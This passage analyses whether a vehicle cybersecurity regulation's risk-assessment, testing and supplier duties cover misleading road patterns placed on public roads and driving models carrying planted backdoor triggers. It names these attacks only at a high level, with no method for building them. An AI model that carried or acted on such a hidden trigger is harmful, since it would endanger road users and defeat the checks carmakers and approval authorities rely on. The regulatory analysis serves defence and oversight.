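The regulation's general duties could still cover misleading road patterns. A carmaker must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies, and do "appropriate and sufficient testing" of the protections before approval. The approval authority must then test a sample of those protections on a vehicle, focusing on the high risks. If the carmaker rated misleading road patterns as a high risk, tests of the defences against them should follow. If it overlooked them,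 the authority would have to argue that they were a relevant risk.

The regulation's list of threats includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The listed protection is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which does little against a patch on a public road because the attacker never touches the car. If a listed protection isn't sufficient, the carmaker has to find another. Elsewhere the regulation suggests comparing data from different sources to defend against manipulated sensor data, but the threats there are falsified driving records and evasion of monitoring systems.

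Planted triggers fit the regulation's list somewhat better, because it includes hardware or software engineered to enable an attack. That would seem to cover a driving model with a backdoor. Carmakers must also manage risks from their suppliers, although the regulation doesn't prescribe any way to look for a backdoor.
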